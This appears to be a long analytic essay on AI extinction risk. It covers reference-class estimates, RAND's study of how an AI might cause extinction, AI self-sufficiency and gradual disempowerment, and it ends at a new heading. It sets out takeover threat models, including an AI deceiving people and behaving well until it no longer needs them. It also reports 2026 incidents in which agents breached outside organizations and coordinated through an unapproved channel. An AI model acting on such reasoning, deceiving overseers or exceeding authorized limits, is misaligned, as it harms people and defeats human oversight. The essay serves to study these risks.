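Freitas-Groff collected figures from several reference classes to see what each would suggest about extinction within fifty years of the arrival of AI more capable than humans. The estimates in the table are averages, weighted by how informative he judged each figure to be.

| What the class counts | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Species lost after a more capable species arrives | 6.7% | 0 and 67% |
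| Human extinction from known threats, such as asteroids and engineered pathogens | 0.005% | 0 and 0.056% |
| Human extinction from an invention that looked threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% and 6.3% |
| An AI system like those built so far killing 8 billion people | 0.07% | 0 and 0.1% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | Almost 0 and 58.5% |

The first average is over 1,000 times the second, and the difference doesn't come from any new evidence about AI. Freitas-Groff has little confidence in some of the other rows. Few AI incidents have killed anyone, so the fourth row extrapolates from a handful of deaths to 8 billion, and he calls the fit "tenuous". Product recalls are also very different from extinctions.

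Depending on how he combines the classes, his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03 to 4 percent. He calls the exercise rough and offers the figures as a starting point. They are high enough that concern about AI does not depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, but most of the classes do not support a chance of extinction above 50 percent.

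His estimates for control of resources are much higher. Using figures such as the share of land that humans use and the share of assets that governments and companies hold, he estimates that AI might control 5 to 60 percent of humanity's present resources, with averages of 16 to 26 percent. He places the risk of all existential outcomes, including permanent disempowerment, between these figures and those for extinction. The comparisons therefore support fears of losing control more than predictions of extinction.

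The estimate for displaced species depends heavily on how "newly capable species" is defined. Half of all megafauna species died out after humans arrived, so if humans are the only relevant example, the estimate is 50 percent. But Freitas-Groff knows of no other great ape that has caused an extinction, so if all eight living species of great ape count as examples, his estimate falls to about 6 percent. If all 450 or so species of primates count, it falls to 0.11 percent. Someone who wanted a particular answer could probably find a reasonable-sounding definition that produced it.

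### No technology has killed everyone yet

The argument from past inventions is the most popular reply to the mammoths. People have feared many technologies, and none has caused human extinction, so AI probably won't either. Freitas-Groff's method makes it possible to say how much reassurance this provides. Suppose that n threatening inventions have appeared without causing extinction, and that someone starts with no firm opinion about how often such inventions do. Then a standard statistical rule gives

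**chance that the next one causes extinction = 0.5 ÷ (n + 1)**

Freitas-Groff's fifty-year figures correspond to counting either nine broad kinds of threatening invention or 81 separate ones. With nine, the chance is 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5 percent. With 81, it is about 0.6 percent. Neither figure is low for the end of humanity. The record rules out very little on its own. Even if the true chance were 40 percent each time, nine harmless outcomes in a row would still happen about 1 percent of the time. He treats the estimates as something like an upper limit, because they ignore other evidence that extinction is rare, including humanity's long survival.

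Adding more inventions to the list would help only if they could have killed everyone. Nobody could have done that with a plow or a steam engine, so their harmlessness is no evidence about inventions that might be capable of it. Steinhardt, who also counts the record of technology in AI's favor, points out that AI, unlike almost every other technology, can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate in groups, properties it shares with epidemics, invasive species and organized humans.

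A related argument is that extinction is so rare that people should keep their estimates very low unless there is strong evidence to the contrary. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an Astral Codex Ten post responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. It would be odd to take comfort in the fact that no starship has ever destroyed humanity, since none has ever come. The example shows that a base rate of zero means little when there have been no relevant cases, but it does not show that AI is more like the starship than like the steam engine.

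### Catastrophes since 1500

Steinhardt's numbers are for catastrophes, so they bear on p_cat more than on extinction. He counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, which implies about a 2 percent chance of such an event each year. All were wars, famines or epidemics. Events that kill 10 percent are about a tenth as likely, at 0.2 percent a year, or roughly 5 percent over 25 years. Steinhardt expects AI to add another 10 percentage points to that 5 percent, but this is a personal forecast that he does not derive from the historical count.

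These rates could be misleading because older records are incomplete and there have been far fewer famines and major wars since about 1960. Many disasters also had more than one cause, as when hunger left people too weak to survive a disease, so dividing them into separate kinds is partly arbitrary. Steinhardt also mentions Toba as a catastrophe that killed 97 percent of humanity, but archaeological evidence that people lived through the eruption has made that figure outdated. This doesn't affect the rates, since Toba is not among the 11 events.

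The rates are also somewhat reassuring, though Steinhardt does not discuss this. If an event ten times as deadly were always a tenth as frequent, something would kill everyone about once every 5,000 years. Humanity could hardly have lasted 200,000 years at that rate. Unless such disasters were much rarer in prehistory, the pattern must fail before deaths reach 100 percent of the population, and wars, famines and epidemics must kill everyone far less often than the frequency of smaller disasters would suggest. This fits the idea that the last survivors are hard to reach, at least for these causes.

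### The dispute over the outside view

Forecasters take the outside view when they predict from how similar cases turned out, and the inside view when they reason from the details of the case itself. The outside view often works better. In one experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were only asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

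On a mailing list in 2005, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether this lesson applies to AI (Hanson 2005, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*). Yudkowsky held that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to allow an outside view. Hanson suggested collecting cases in which someone had predicted an event and called it unlike anything before, then checking how many of those events happened. Yudkowsky objected that anyone proposing this set of cases already had a good idea of what it would show. He asked why they shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N.

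Hanson conceded that leaving out cases because of the conclusion they support can bias the result. But he thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view would usually improve on it, and that people are too quick to see their own problem as unique.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Another writer had dismissed the idea that AI would transform the world by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson compared it with the beginnings of farming and industry, each of which had made the economy grow much faster, and projected that the economy might next double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, it would contain the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which would suggest a far bigger change than farming or industry. He called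 this exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis". The LessWrong page *Inside Outside View* notes that when two people claim the outside view for different classes, appealing to it again will not settle their disagreement.

Yudkowsky's test is whether the past cases are as similar to the new case as they are to each other. A student's next essay meets this test because it is much like the previous ones, but AI differs too much from agriculture to meet it. Hanson protested in the comments that he had never tried to end the debate and had spent much time on arguments about how AI would work. He wanted to know how reliable concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had been when other people used them to make predictions.

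Yudkowsky's demanding test also counts against comparisons that his own side likes. The arrival of AI differs from the arrival of hunters in Australia at least as much as it does from the invention of farming. But Hanson's defense of crude comparisons works only if they roughly agree, and here the averages range from 0.005 to 6.7 percent. Freitas-Groff uses them more modestly, collecting many reference classes to show which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. People can then argue about whether those classes deserve the weight.

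### Choosing a better class

The cases in a good reference class share the cause that is supposed to produce the outcome. If AI could meet its own needs and did not care about people, displaced species would be a better comparison than asteroid impacts. If it depended on human labor, a domesticated animal or an ordinary machine might be closer.

The outcome must also have been possible in the past cases, which excludes most inventions. The cases should provide evidence about the same quantity, so the frequency of Steinhardt's wars and famines, which bears on p_cat, cannot replace evidence about Q.

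The result should also stay about the same if past cases are grouped in another reasonable way. It changes greatly for Neanderthals, who lasted about 200,000 years. Freitas-Groff groups them with natural risks, as evidence for a yearly extinction rate of about 1 in 200,000, or 0.025 percent over fifty years. If Homo sapiens displaced them, they belong with the species that met a more capable competitor, where they count as one extinction in one encounter. Archaeologists do not yet know why the Neanderthals vanished, so nobody can say which grouping is right, and one case would be weak evidence for a forecast either way.

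People should choose their comparison classes before they know what those classes show, or else report the ones that count against their view. Someone who cites mammoths should also mention the animals that survived in Africa, and someone who cites harmless inventions should say how many of them could have killed everyone. The record of inventions is the more natural starting point for today's AI, because people build, power and repair it. The case for starting with displaced species instead grows stronger as AI depends less on people.

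## Whether AI could reach every survivor

Comparisons with mammoths or steam engines can't show whether an AI could physically kill everybody. In May 2025 three RAND researchers, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed. It leaves aside whether any AI would try.

### Three dangers and how many people they would leave

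According to Vermeer in Scientific American, the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. This put the burden of proof on the claim that AI was such a threat. The team supposed that people were too adaptable, too numerous and too dispersed to be wiped out. They then tried to refute the hypothesis by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change. One convincing scenario would have been enough, but only if it ended with every human dead.

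Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Even if an AI could launch them all, the team concluded, the blasts, the fallout and the cold that followed would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The asteroid comparison is weak evidence that humans would survive, because large animals fared badly after that impact. The number of people and the amount of farmland out of range are better reasons to expect survivors.

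The team could not rule out disease as a cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, far more than the few thousand that Vermeer thinks the species would need to recover. To leave only 5,000, it could spare about one person in 1.6 million. But the team thought a pathogen could probably be close to 100 percent lethal. Isolation would then be humanity's protection, because some communities would cut themselves off and an AI would need another way to kill them.

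The 800,000 survivors would also be scattered, which makes the figure less reassuring. One survivor in 10,000 means one person in a small town and about 1,000 in a city of 10 million, so many would have nobody nearby to farm with or have children with. A few hundred islanders who closed their harbor before the disease arrived would be better placed, because they would still have their families, boats and skills. ÓhÉigeartaigh allows for this by saying that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave the rest unable to support themselves or reproduce.

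The team judged that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, since people could move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tons of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make in a year, could leave no habitable place on Earth. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news report that quotes the study at length, gives the team's verdict on this scenario as "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team added that it was unclear what AI would contribute to such a plan, which would involve hiding a vast industrial effort from everyone who might stop it.

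The disasters that humans have survived eased after a time, left some places habitable and did not pursue the survivors. The table compares RAND's three dangers on these points.

| Danger | Would it end by itself? | Would some places stay habitable? | Would an AI have to pursue survivors? | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yes, the cold would ease over years | Yes | Yes | No plausible way to extinction |
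| Engineered disease | Yes, once it ran out of people to infect | Yes, for people who isolated themselves | Yes | Cannot rule it out |
| Deliberate extreme warming | Not for hundreds or thousands of years | No | No | A true extinction threat, though AI's part is unclear |

The only danger the team confirmed is one that lasts and leaves no refuge. An AI would not have to track anyone down if nowhere on the planet were habitable, although people who reject the historical argument often talk about an AI hunting survivors.

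The team acknowledged that judging each danger separately is somewhat artificial. A capable adversary might combine methods, so that one reached the people another had missed. Survivors of a collapse would also be less able to cope with the next natural disaster, so the team thought the risk of extinction could be high even if a viable population remained. Sienicki and Sienicki warn more generally that blocking one pathway lowers the risk from that pathway but gives little indication of the overall risk until someone has examined the alternatives.

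### Four things an AI would need

According to the team, an AI that set out to cause extinction would fail unless it had four things:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to carry on without people to maintain it.

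The first two mostly determine whether a disaster happens, while the other two directly affect recovery. Isolation protects people only if they start it in time, and islanders who don't know about a threat have no reason to close their harbor. The better an AI hid its plans, the fewer refuges there would be when it attacked.

The fourth requirement matters here because an AI would still have to find the last isolated communities after society had started to collapse, when it would be losing any human technicians it relied on. The Sociable quotes the study's conclusion that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Koçak and colleagues found the same argument among the podcast guests they analyzed. One guest expected superintelligence to arrive before AI could sustain itself, so that a collapse of civilization would destroy the AI and leave some humans alive.

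The third and fourth requirements are hard to meet together. An AI that needs human helpers has to keep them alive and cooperative, so it can't safely start killing until it can manage without them. That gives people time to notice what is going on, but it also gives a patient AI a reason to behave well in the meantime.

The four requirements probably aren't independent. A system that could run mines and power stations without people would already control many physical systems, and skill at planning would help a system meet every requirement except the objective. If each requirement had a 50 percent chance of being met, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent if they were independent and 50 percent if they always came together. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

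### Extinction as a side effect

Some dispute that an AI would need the objective of causing extinction. Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That is probably true of those scenarios, but *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* describes a different one, in which a ruling superintelligence's industry kills people the AI never targeted. That industry's output could double much faster than any human economy's.

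Growth of this kind could become deadly through the heat it gives off. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. By a rough calculation, an industry that started at the size of ours would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun after 12 or 13 doublings, and the planet would be too hot for people well before that. Those doublings would take nearly four centuries at one every 30 years, or about 13 years at one a year.

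Another guest in Koçak and colleagues' sample argued that the Earth lacks the energy and materials for runaway growth, and that a system that destroyed its surroundings would destroy itself. The first point is a real constraint. Solar panels on the ground mostly redirect heat that the ground would have absorbed anyway, so overheating the planet through such growth would take something like fusion power or energy collected in space. The second point depends on machines needing the same surroundings as people, but data centers don't need crops.

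AISafety.info lists the ways people might still survive. They might never build a superintelligence, or they might succeed in giving it human values. They might control it so well that it never tried to take over, or stop it partway. The superintelligence might care about people slightly, perhaps because of some deal. Extinction as a side effect could happen only if all of these failed, but it could happen without any human or machine wanting people dead. RAND's analysis of three weapons does not rule it out.

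### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organization that informs the public about threats to human survival, thought RAND had asked the wrong question. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, then rule. An AI might do the same, helped by propaganda and hired people. Once in control, it could end humanity by any method and at any pace. Gaining control would therefore be the hard part, and would require far fewer deaths than extinction.

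The organization's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of some 9 million, to surrender. Its figure of 0.01 percent of the population is about right, since 1,150 out of 9 million is 0.013 percent. Including the roughly 2,300 Dutch soldiers killed in the same campaign would raise the share to only about 0.04 percent.

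However, Germany needed more than these deaths to gain control. Its troops had already overrun much of the country, and it was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. The commander of the Dutch forces decided to surrender, not the population of 9 million, and the government escaped to London and continued the war with its navy and colonies. An AI that killed the same proportion of people without an army on the ground might get a very different response.

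The Dutch could also surrender believing that most of them would live. People who thought an AI meant to kill them all would gain nothing by surrendering, though the AI could lie about its intentions. The Germans needed Dutch food, factory workers and officials, which gave the population a little leverage. People would have no such leverage over a self-sufficient AI. The occupation ended because Allied armies arrived from outside, and no outside army could come if an AI controlled the whole world.

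The occupation supports the organization's argument better than the surrender does. Using population registers and with help from Dutch officials, the occupiers deported and murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, more than 100,000 people. They could not have done this before they controlled the country. But even with that control, they did not find everyone. Thousands of Jews survived in hiding in a small, flat, crowded country because other people sheltered them and because the occupation ended after five years.

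Other kinds of lost control look even less like Rotterdam. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites three ways in which AI could disempower people: it could dominate them, undermine their ability to get what they want, or come to play the key role in deciding humanity's future. A military occupation is mainly an example of domination. The other two could happen without a surrender or even a single death.

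Getting from loss of control to extinction therefore needs a separate argument. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that researchers had described only in broad terms how loss of control could lead to catastrophe. It pointed out that computer viruses have long been able to spread in huge numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet. These viruses don't plan or acquire resources, so they are a poor guide to how a capable AI would behave, but they show that losing control of something doesn't always lead to catastrophe.

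A footnote to *But why would the AI kill us* suggests that an AI that had already won might still kill people because that could be easier than watching them all closely enough to stop them from building a rival superintelligence.

Redwood Research also treats control and extinction as separate questions. The author guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people now alive would die, on average across the possible outcomes, and that the chance of literal extinction would be about 25 percent.

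The claim about unlimited time is the best part of the organization's reply, because a search that leaves survivors for centuries can still eventually find them all if it never stops. Suppose 100 groups of survivors are in hiding, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of being found and killed. After 300 years, the period within which Redwood Research's author counts an extinction as caused by the takeover, about five groups would probably be left. After 1,000 years, the chance of even one being left would be less than 1 in 200.

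This calculation leaves out births. Groups can grow and divide. If they founded new settlements faster than the AI destroyed old ones, they could last indefinitely, though only by staying small and inconspicuous.

### Methods nobody has thought of

The Observatory also complained that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and warming. To judge what a superintelligence could do, the RAND team had to guess the plans of something much smarter than itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. Viruses killed people before modern medicine, when hardly anyone could have conceived of a virus.

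One reader of the Observatory's reply objected that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, so critics should begin by naming a strategy that RAND had missed. This is a fair demand. If critics respond to each method shown to fail by suggesting that there is another, unnamed one, no evidence could ever count against them. Nobody can test a method that hasn't been described, or say how likely it is to work.

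The past offers some indirect evidence, though, about how complete such lists are. A list of ways to kill everyone made in 1925 would have contained none of RAND's three in their modern form. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and in the 1970s they learned to engineer genes and recognized how strongly some industrial gases could warm the planet. A list made in 2025 is probably incomplete too, so it would be unreasonable to put the chance of an unknown method at zero.

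The possibility that AI could use an unknown method to kill everyone does not justify a high probability of extinction. Nuclear weapons were unknown in 1925, and according to RAND's analysis they still can't kill everyone. New technology may also produce defenses that nobody has thought of.

Critics can make the objection easier to test, without naming a weapon, by saying what the weapon would have to do. Any method must either make the whole planet uninhabitable or reach every group of survivors. Both would take energy, materials and time, which other people can try to estimate. AISafety.info's argument does fairly well by this standard because it relies on industrial growth and waste heat, which people already understand, rather than a secret invention. But it also assumes an AI that can run and expand an industry by itself.

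### What depends on a single blow

In Redwood Research's breakdown of its 25 percent estimate, the main danger to the species would come after the takeover. About 15 percentage points come from the AI's industrial expansion, about 4 from AIs that want people dead, and only about 5 from the killing involved in taking power. Redwood calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, so the exact figures mean little. But even someone who takes an AI takeover seriously thinks the takeover itself would probably leave survivors.

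A commenter on the notes reached very different probabilities, mainly because they disagreed with the author about the aftermath. The author thinks the AI is about 85 percent likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, while the commenter puts this at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Neither estimate depends on how many people live in the Sahara or on remote islands. If the commenter is right, industrial expansion would be much more likely to cause extinction.

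The claim that humans are too numerous and dispersed for one attack to kill them all is therefore well supported, at least for the methods RAND studied that leave some of the Earth habitable. It applies to a nuclear war that an AI starts, most engineered diseases, and a takeover that people stop partway.

The expectation that the survivors would then recover is much less secure, because it assumes that the AI would stop searching for them and taking over the land. If the AI broke down once its technicians were dead, the catastrophe would be a single blow, and the survivors' chances would be much closer to those of people who survived past catastrophes.

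## Whether AI could keep running without people and prevent recovery

Today's AI would break down soon after the people who maintain it died. AI systems run on chips in data centers, which need electricity, cooling and a steady supply of spare parts, and people provide all of these. To prevent recovery, an AI would have to keep running after the collapse it had caused.

### How long the machines would last

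Electricity would probably fail first. Grid operators have to match supply to demand from moment to moment, and many power stations need regular deliveries of fuel. Without staff, most grids would probably go down within days or weeks, though a hydroelectric dam might run for longer. Data centers have backup generators, but usually with fuel for a few days at most.

The table gives rough times for the main things computing needs. The chip figure comes from AI Impacts, and the others are estimates based on how people normally run such systems.

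| What computing needs | How long it might last without human labor | What would go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity | Days to weeks | Fuel runs out and faults spread |
| Cooling | Minutes without power, perhaps months with it | Pumps fail and filters clog |
| Spare parts | Months to years | Stocks run out, and somebody has to fit them |
| Chips already in use | 5 to 7 years | They wear out |
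| Chip factories | Hours to days | They need constant power, very pure water and specialist staff |
| Mining and transport | Days, though scrap and stockpiles could replace new material for years | Vehicles need fuel and repairs |

Chip factories would be especially hard to restart. As AI Impacts points out, each step in making advanced chips depends on a few companies in different parts of the world. Much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of their engineers, and other organizations have struggled to copy it.

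An AI that lasted only as long as its chips would probably miss most survivors. Suppose again that 100 groups are in hiding, each with a 1 percent chance per year of being found. The AI would find about seven of them in seven years, and would need about 70 years to find half.

An AI that still controlled a few capable robots might last much longer by leaving the grid. Solar panels can work for about 30 years, and the robots could connect them to batteries and chips taken from empty buildings. If the AI needed 1,000 chips at a time and collected a million, it would have enough for 60 years even if 99 percent of them were useless. It might also make new chips in a simpler kind of factory, using machines that draw circuits with an electron beam. These machines are far slower than the ones chipmakers use now, but they are easier to build, and an AI with no customers could accept the slower pace.

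This plan depends on the robots. From the first day, they would have to repair the panels, the batteries and one another.

### When AI might manage without people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organization METR, proposed a demanding definition of self-sufficient AI in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in early 2026. AI systems and their machinery would have to be able to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first they might improve their software to fit more copies onto existing chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more power stations. They would also need to replace materials that ran out and protect themselves from rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the Sun and can damage power grids.

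An AI whose only goal was to stop survivors from rebuilding would not have to grow, but it would still have to replace whatever wore out.

Cotra thinks that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She debated this with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

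Cotra and Lee disagreed mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the problem is more likely poor control than poor bodies, in which case better AI would make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Robot hands lack the touch and precision of human ones, and a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is not worth buying, whereas a human body can work for decades. He also recalled a company whose simple wheeled delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere when he visited. Six years later, the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere. He expects that going from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years.

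Lee also asked what would happen if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI systems on much of the missing knowledge, because automating that work is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

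Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI, and Lee agreed. Cotra would like researchers to measure this number over time. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to recruit or coerce enough people to keep itself running.

The researcher Damon Binder expects automation to move quickly once AI can do any job that a person can do remotely. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he used US government data on what each industry buys from the others to work out how fast an automated economy could reproduce itself. He found that its physical output could double about once a year. Building the first robots and factories would take several years, because the economy has few of them now.

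*The AI industrial explosion part 5* breaks down the work that such an economy would need. More than half of the tasks would no longer be necessary or could be done remotely. Another 6 percent involve operating vehicles and other machines, and 8 percent involve inspecting things or reading instruments. The remaining 33 percent require a body that can move around and handle objects. About half of this manual work is in factories, where engineers can design the surroundings to suit machines. Around a third is outdoors, and 18 percent is in maintenance and repair occupations.

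Repair is especially hard to automate because breakdowns vary and often happen in cramped places. Humanoid robots under remote control can already fold laundry and load a dishwasher, slowly and clumsily, but their makers have shown them doing little heavy or forceful work. The Chinese company Unitree shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, and its G1 model costs $13,500. Binder guesses that if people tried to automate everything today, they would fail at a few percent of tasks. The hardest would be threading cables and working by touch where a camera cannot see.

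Binder argues that the tasks left to people would hardly slow growth, because people who had lost other jobs could do them. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. But to do without people, an AI would need every essential task to be automated. A system that could do 95 percent of its own work would still fail if the other 5 percent included repairing its power supply. Fast industrial growth could therefore begin before AI could survive without humanity, though the gap might be short. At one doubling a year, 20-fold growth takes a little over four years, and Binder expects the last tasks to be automated by about then.

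### Acting early or waiting

One of RAND's four requirements is that the AI could carry on without people. If an AI that could not yet do this destroyed the economy, it would shut itself down too. If it waited, it would need people to build the machines that could replace them, and they might stop it first.

One reply is that an AI might act early anyway, either because it misjudged its abilities or because survival was not one of its goals. AI Impacts accepts that an AI could commit the equivalent of murder-suicide, but argues that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek control or kill everyone. An AI with such goals would have reason to test whether it could run its supply chain before relying on it.

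Some of the damage could continue even if the AI soon broke down. An engineered pathogen would go on spreading after the data centers lost power, and the industrial gases that RAND considered could keep the planet hot for centuries. The AI's failure would improve the chance of recovery only if people could survive this continuing damage.

An AI could also take control without destroying the economy by keeping workers alive. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI could control the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks. AI Impacts thinks this would be difficult, because the necessary workers are scattered across many countries and the AI would need all of them to cooperate. It would become easier as fewer workers were needed. While this arrangement lasted, many people would survive, though they might already be disempowered.

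The argument that waiting is dangerous for an AI assumes that people would notice what it is doing. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would see ordinary robot infrastructure and attack it before it was complete. Until then, the AI would depend on a few data centers that people could bomb, sabotage or cut off from electricity. AI Impacts adds that it is probably easier to tell whether an AI is making chips or running a power grid than whether it is lying about its goals.

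But people might see the robots and welcome them. Companies want automated factories because they expect to profit from them, and Cotra expects AI developers and chipmakers to race to automate their own operations. Binder doubts that governments could prevent this for long, since any country that allowed it would become much richer than its neighbors. *The industrial explosion* predicts that AI will begin by directing human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that robots will then take over the manual work. An AI that wanted to become independent might need to do little more than be useful while people built everything it needed.

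AI might also need fewer robots if it invented tiny biological machines that copied themselves. Cotra takes this possibility seriously, but Lee thinks it might require a new kind of technology that would take decades to develop.

The dilemma is therefore a strong reason to doubt that an AI could block recovery today, but a much weaker one if companies have already automated mines, power stations and repair work for their own reasons. For an AI takeover, Q should fall as AI needs fewer people, even if the survivors are just as numerous and dispersed.

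### What current systems have done

Tests show that AI systems have improved at some of the skills they would need to escape human control. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measured abilities relevant to self-replication, in which an AI copies itself onto other computers. The tasks included passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing time from a cloud provider. On a set of 11 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

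The models were better at obtaining money and computing time than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If five independent steps each had a 60 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all five would be about 8 percent. The tests were also simplified, and the institute says in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or would try to without being told. It tested models released up to October 2025, so newer ones may do better.

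These results are about copying software, and the copies would need working computers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own computing and moves to another rented machine if it loses one. Such an agent might no longer need a human sponsor, but it would need customers and cloud companies, and a collapse of the economy would remove both.

In 2026, some AI agents also acted outside the limits their developers had set. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests. In August, METR published a brief independent investigation of an OpenAI security test in which about 700 agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents exchanged messages through an unapproved channel. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

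These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can pursue goals in ways their developers did not authorize, and the OpenAI case shows that large numbers of them can coordinate. But people powered, cooled and repaired the computers throughout, so the incidents provide no evidence that the agents could have kept running on their own.

### Losing control without a catastrophe

People could lose control of their future without any attack or collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. People influence these systems deliberately as voters and shoppers, and also simply by being needed as workers. About 60 percent of US economic output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of output. Companies therefore have to sell things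 that people want, and people can buy them mainly because they have jobs. If AI did most of the work, people would have less influence both as workers and as customers.

Competition could cause this even if no AI tried to seize power. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Students would avoid training for jobs they expected AI to take, so people would lose skills even before AI could fully replace them. Voters might try to protect human jobs, but companies that profited from automation could spend some of that money on changing laws and public opinion.

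In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain comfortable, perhaps because they own shares or receive state payments, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until many cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction. For that to happen, people would have to remain powerless while their basic needs went unmet, which is a much stronger claim than that they would lose influence.

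The survival record provides little evidence about either version. It shows populations and societies recovering after a shock ended, but gradual disempowerment involves no such shock, and the economy might even grow quickly while it happens.

Governments that treated people badly are a closer precedent. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst of them relied on human workers and would eventually collapse if they failed to meet people's basic needs. A government that could run its economy and army with machines would not have this limit. Binder compares such a government to oil states, whose rulers can ignore their citizens because their money comes from oil instead of taxes. The comparison is a useful warning, but Norway also has a lot of oil and has remained a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that the institutions a country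 has before automation could make a difference.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AI still needed people for repairs or difficult decisions, those people would keep some influence. A gradual loss of control could also end in a sudden disaster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. People would then have a shock to recover from, but they might have forgotten how to do much of the work recovery required.

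Handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people may keep the right to make the final decision, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss of control would become permanent if none of these gave people a realistic way to regain it.

All of them can weaken without anyone formally giving them up. A minister's legal power to overrule an AI is not much use if nobody in the ministry can do the AI's job. If a country stopped training people for some kind of work, then after 40 years nearly everyone who knew how to do it would have retired. Switching off an AI that ran the food supply might also cause a famine, so people might never dare to do it even if they still had the power.

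People could reverse the process more easily if they kept practicing essential skills and maintained systems that could take over from the AI. They could also resist more easily if their income did not depend entirely on the companies replacing them. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Making each AI follow its developer's intentions would not be enough, because the developers and their customers would still have reasons to replace people.

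Recovery would also depend heavily on whether AI had become self-sufficient. As long as it needed millions of people to maintain its power stations and make its chips, those people could regain some control by refusing to work. They would have to act together, and the strike might cut off their own electricity and water. If robots could do all that work, a strike would no longer threaten the AI.

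## Who must prove what in the argument

Nobody has yet seen an AI try to hunt down the survivors of a catastrophe. With no such case to settle the dispute, each side tends to say that the other has to prove its claim.

### Where a burden of proof comes from

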